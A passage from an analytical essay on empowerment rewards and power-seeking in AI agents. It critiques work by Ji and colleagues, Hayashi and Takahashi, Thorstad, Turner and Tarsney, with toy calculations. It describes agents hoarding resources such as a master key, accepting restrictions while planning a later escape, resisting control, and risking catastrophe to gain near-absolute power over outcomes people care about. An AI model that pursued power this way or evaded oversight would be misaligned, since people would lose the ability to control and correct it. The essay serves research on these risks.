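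Ji and colleagues define their objective as a discounted sum of empowerment over time, with no level at which the agent has enough. Adding such a reward to a task can cause problems. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, plus 0.1 per step for each bit of empowerment. It has 3 bits, and its discount factor is 0.99. If a delivery ends the episode, keeping the parcel forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30, so the robot never delivers. If the episode continues after the delivery, the robot can deliver the parcel and still collect the empowerment reward. It might then deliver every parcel but never return the master key, which a designer would be less likely to notice than a failure to deliver.

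A planner may also keep the key, either because it expects another delivery tomorrow or because it is unsure whether the last one succeeded. The contrast is clearest when the agent knows that its task is over, which may be rare outside simple games.

Whether an agent accepts a temporary loss of empowerment for a larger gain depends on how it uses its reward. Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment and could permanently have 5, but only by going through a passage where it has 2. If it only compares neighbouring states, it never enters the passage. If its policy maximizes the discounted sum of empowerment, it enters when the passage is short enough. It should accept up to 21 steps in the passage at a discount factor of 0.95, which Ji and colleagues used in Craftax-Classic, but only one step at 0.5.

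This assumes the agent estimates the 5 bits correctly, but an empowerment measure with a short horizon can leave them out. If a key opens a door 100 steps away, a measure with a 20-step horizon gives the agent no credit for carrying it. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) values a key by taking the difference between maps of the agent's empowerment with and without it. This value doesn't depend on any particular goal, but the maps have to extend as far as the door.

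The same limit could make a short-sighted agent easier to catch. A far-sighted agent might accept restrictions for months because it expects to escape them later. An agent with a short-horizon proxy would lose reward throughout that time without foreseeing any later gain, so it should resist early if it has learned to resist at all. People could then notice and correct it while they can still control it. This prediction is based on the form of the reward, and the experiments with empowerment in games do not test it.

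### Can the habit outlast the reward?

Better planners gain less from proxy rewards in many settings, so designers may drop these rewards as agents become more capable. But an agent may keep what it learned from a reward after designers stop using that reward in training.

Ji and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that early rewards can have lasting effects. Agents first trained without part of the empowerment formula ended up with many more achievements than agents trained with the full formula from the start, even though both groups had the same reward at the end. The agents may have kept habits they learned under the early reward, or that reward may simply have helped them discover behaviour that the final reward also favoured.

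In a better-known example that Thorstad describes, Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also came to treat collecting keys as a goal, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. This agent learned to value a resource from its task reward, so a habit of seeking something as a means can also persist after it stops being useful. Thorstad also mentions an experiment in which an agent learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and then caused deforestation elsewhere.

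Turner imagines this failure in much more capable agents. They train on many tasks alongside other agents and learn to value survival, resources and alliances because these helped them succeed, then later pursue them against human interests. Turner calls the details implausibly specific and offers the story as an illustration of the problem.

Thorstad expects such mistakes to become less common as agents grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He argues that a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive. That shows the model understood the game, but a model's answer about a strategy is weaker evidence than its behavior after training has rewarded that strategy thousands of times.

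Other evidence suggests that habits can fade. Training on task rewards alone made Ye and colleagues' two language models explore less. Task training probably removes a habit more readily when the habit reduces reward. A robot that wastes an hour collecting keys will earn less reward, but training may never change one that keeps a key in its pocket and loses no reward by doing so. None of these agents was first rewarded for gaining control itself and then trained without that reward, so we don't know how long such a habit would last.

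### Curiosity in an idealized universal agent

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that even an ideal agent would seek power for reasons other than reward. The argument starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans over all action sequences, so no real computer could run it. The paper uses a variant, Self-AIXI, which avoids the exhaustive search by predicting its own future actions from a weighted mixture of policies.

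Hayashi and Takahashi's version of Self-AIXI includes a term for the gap between the agent's policy and the optimal one. They interpret this term through the variational bound that Mohamed and Rezende used to estimate empowerment. Their central equation comes to

estimated empowerment = empowerment − gap between the two policies.

The gap shrinks as the agent learns, which raises the estimate. They conclude that an agent that improves its policy also maximizes its empowerment, and that power-seeking therefore follows from curiosity as well as the pursuit of reward.

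The equation doesn't support this conclusion, because a smaller gap brings the estimate closer to the agent's true empowerment without raising the true value. In the five-cell corridor, the gap is zero once the agent has learned the optimal policy, but that policy takes the agent to the prize in cell 5, where the episode ends and the agent has no empowerment.

The interpretation of the term is also doubtful. The bound relies on a network that is given the outcome, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace that network with the agent's own policy, which chooses actions before their outcome exists. An agent that always takes the single best action matches the optimal policy perfectly, yet its actions convey no information because it never does anything else.

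Without this interpretation, little remains that is specific to universal agents. With zero weight on the extra term, the agent is the original Self-AIXI. Hayashi and Takahashi say that even with a positive weight, the agent's behaviour approaches AIXI's reward-maximizing policy in the long run. In that limit, the agent seeks power only as far as it increases expected reward, which is the usual account of power as a means.

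The paper also describes an agent choosing between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little. If both offer the same short-term reward, an agent that looks only at reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers more control. An agent with an explicit empowerment bonus would have this preference, but AIXI would not be indifferent either, because it also considers later reward. The example fits a short-sighted agent with a proxy better than the ideal planner the paper is about. The paper contains no experiments and assumes unlimited computation. It also treats curiosity and empowerment as closely linked, although they led to very different behaviour in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid.

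### From open options to power over people

Even if an agent seeks to keep its options open, it may be no threat to humanity. Thorstad argues that the usual case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown is much weaker. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it was trying.

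Keeping options open also doesn't clearly require disempowering anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that an agent could lose options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. The robot at the doorway is a small example, since it had the most empowerment when the woman was free to hold a door open for it.

Thorstad doesn't discuss agents that are rewarded directly for having options, but some of his objections apply to them too. An agent that maximizes empowerment over its inventory in a game could collect the highest possible reward without contact with people. Anyone arguing that such agents lead to catastrophe would still have to show that controlling people is the best available way to raise the agent's reward, and that the agent can learn to do it.

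Thorstad's objection to counting reward functions has less force when an agent is rewarded directly for having options. He argues that the rearrangements of rewards that Turner and colleagues count don't tell us what an agent will actually want. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and the fact that one could swap these values on paper doesn't mean that he might easily have become a robber. We don't have to guess which reward function an agent might have received if its designer has chosen one that favours options.

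Another of Thorstad's objections is stronger against such an agent than against its original target. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad says that either designers can neutralize dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was misleading.

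An agent that maximizes empowerment might enter a trap full of pointless states. If it can reach any of 1,024 of them in one step, it has 10 bits of empowerment. But such an agent would be useless for most tasks, so its designer would probably stop counting those states, and the trap would no longer attract it.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents tend to seek power. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility and choose among sets of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others as well, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. With a little idealization, this result covers survival and free information, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore expects the result to be most predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute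 power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. He thinks it may predict little in a world with many competing powers.

He discusses a direct desire for power only briefly. He writes that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is natural to suppose that an intrinsic attraction to power is as likely as an intrinsic aversion to it. But once a designer adds a reward for empowerment, we know something about those preferences, and the two are no longer equally likely.

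Tarsney also distinguishes gaining power from taking it from others. If friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's power to get an outcome depends on the others lacking the power to prevent it. An agent that seeks control over outcomes people also care about is therefore more likely to come into conflict with them than one that seeks control over an inventory.

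How much an agent would risk for power also depends on its reward. Suppose there are about a million possible outcomes (2²⁰) and an agent can bring about any of 1,024 of them (2¹⁰). It could try to gain the power to bring about any of the million, but if it fails it will permanently lose all control. Success would give it 20 bits of empowerment, compared with 10 now, so an agent that maximizes empowerment should try only if the risk of failure is below 50 per cent. A planner that will later learn which single outcome it has to bring about, with all outcomes equally likely, should accept a risk of up to 99.9 per cent, because its present chance of success is only about one in a thousand. An agent rewarded for the number of reachable outcomes, instead of the logarithm of that number, would also accept that risk.
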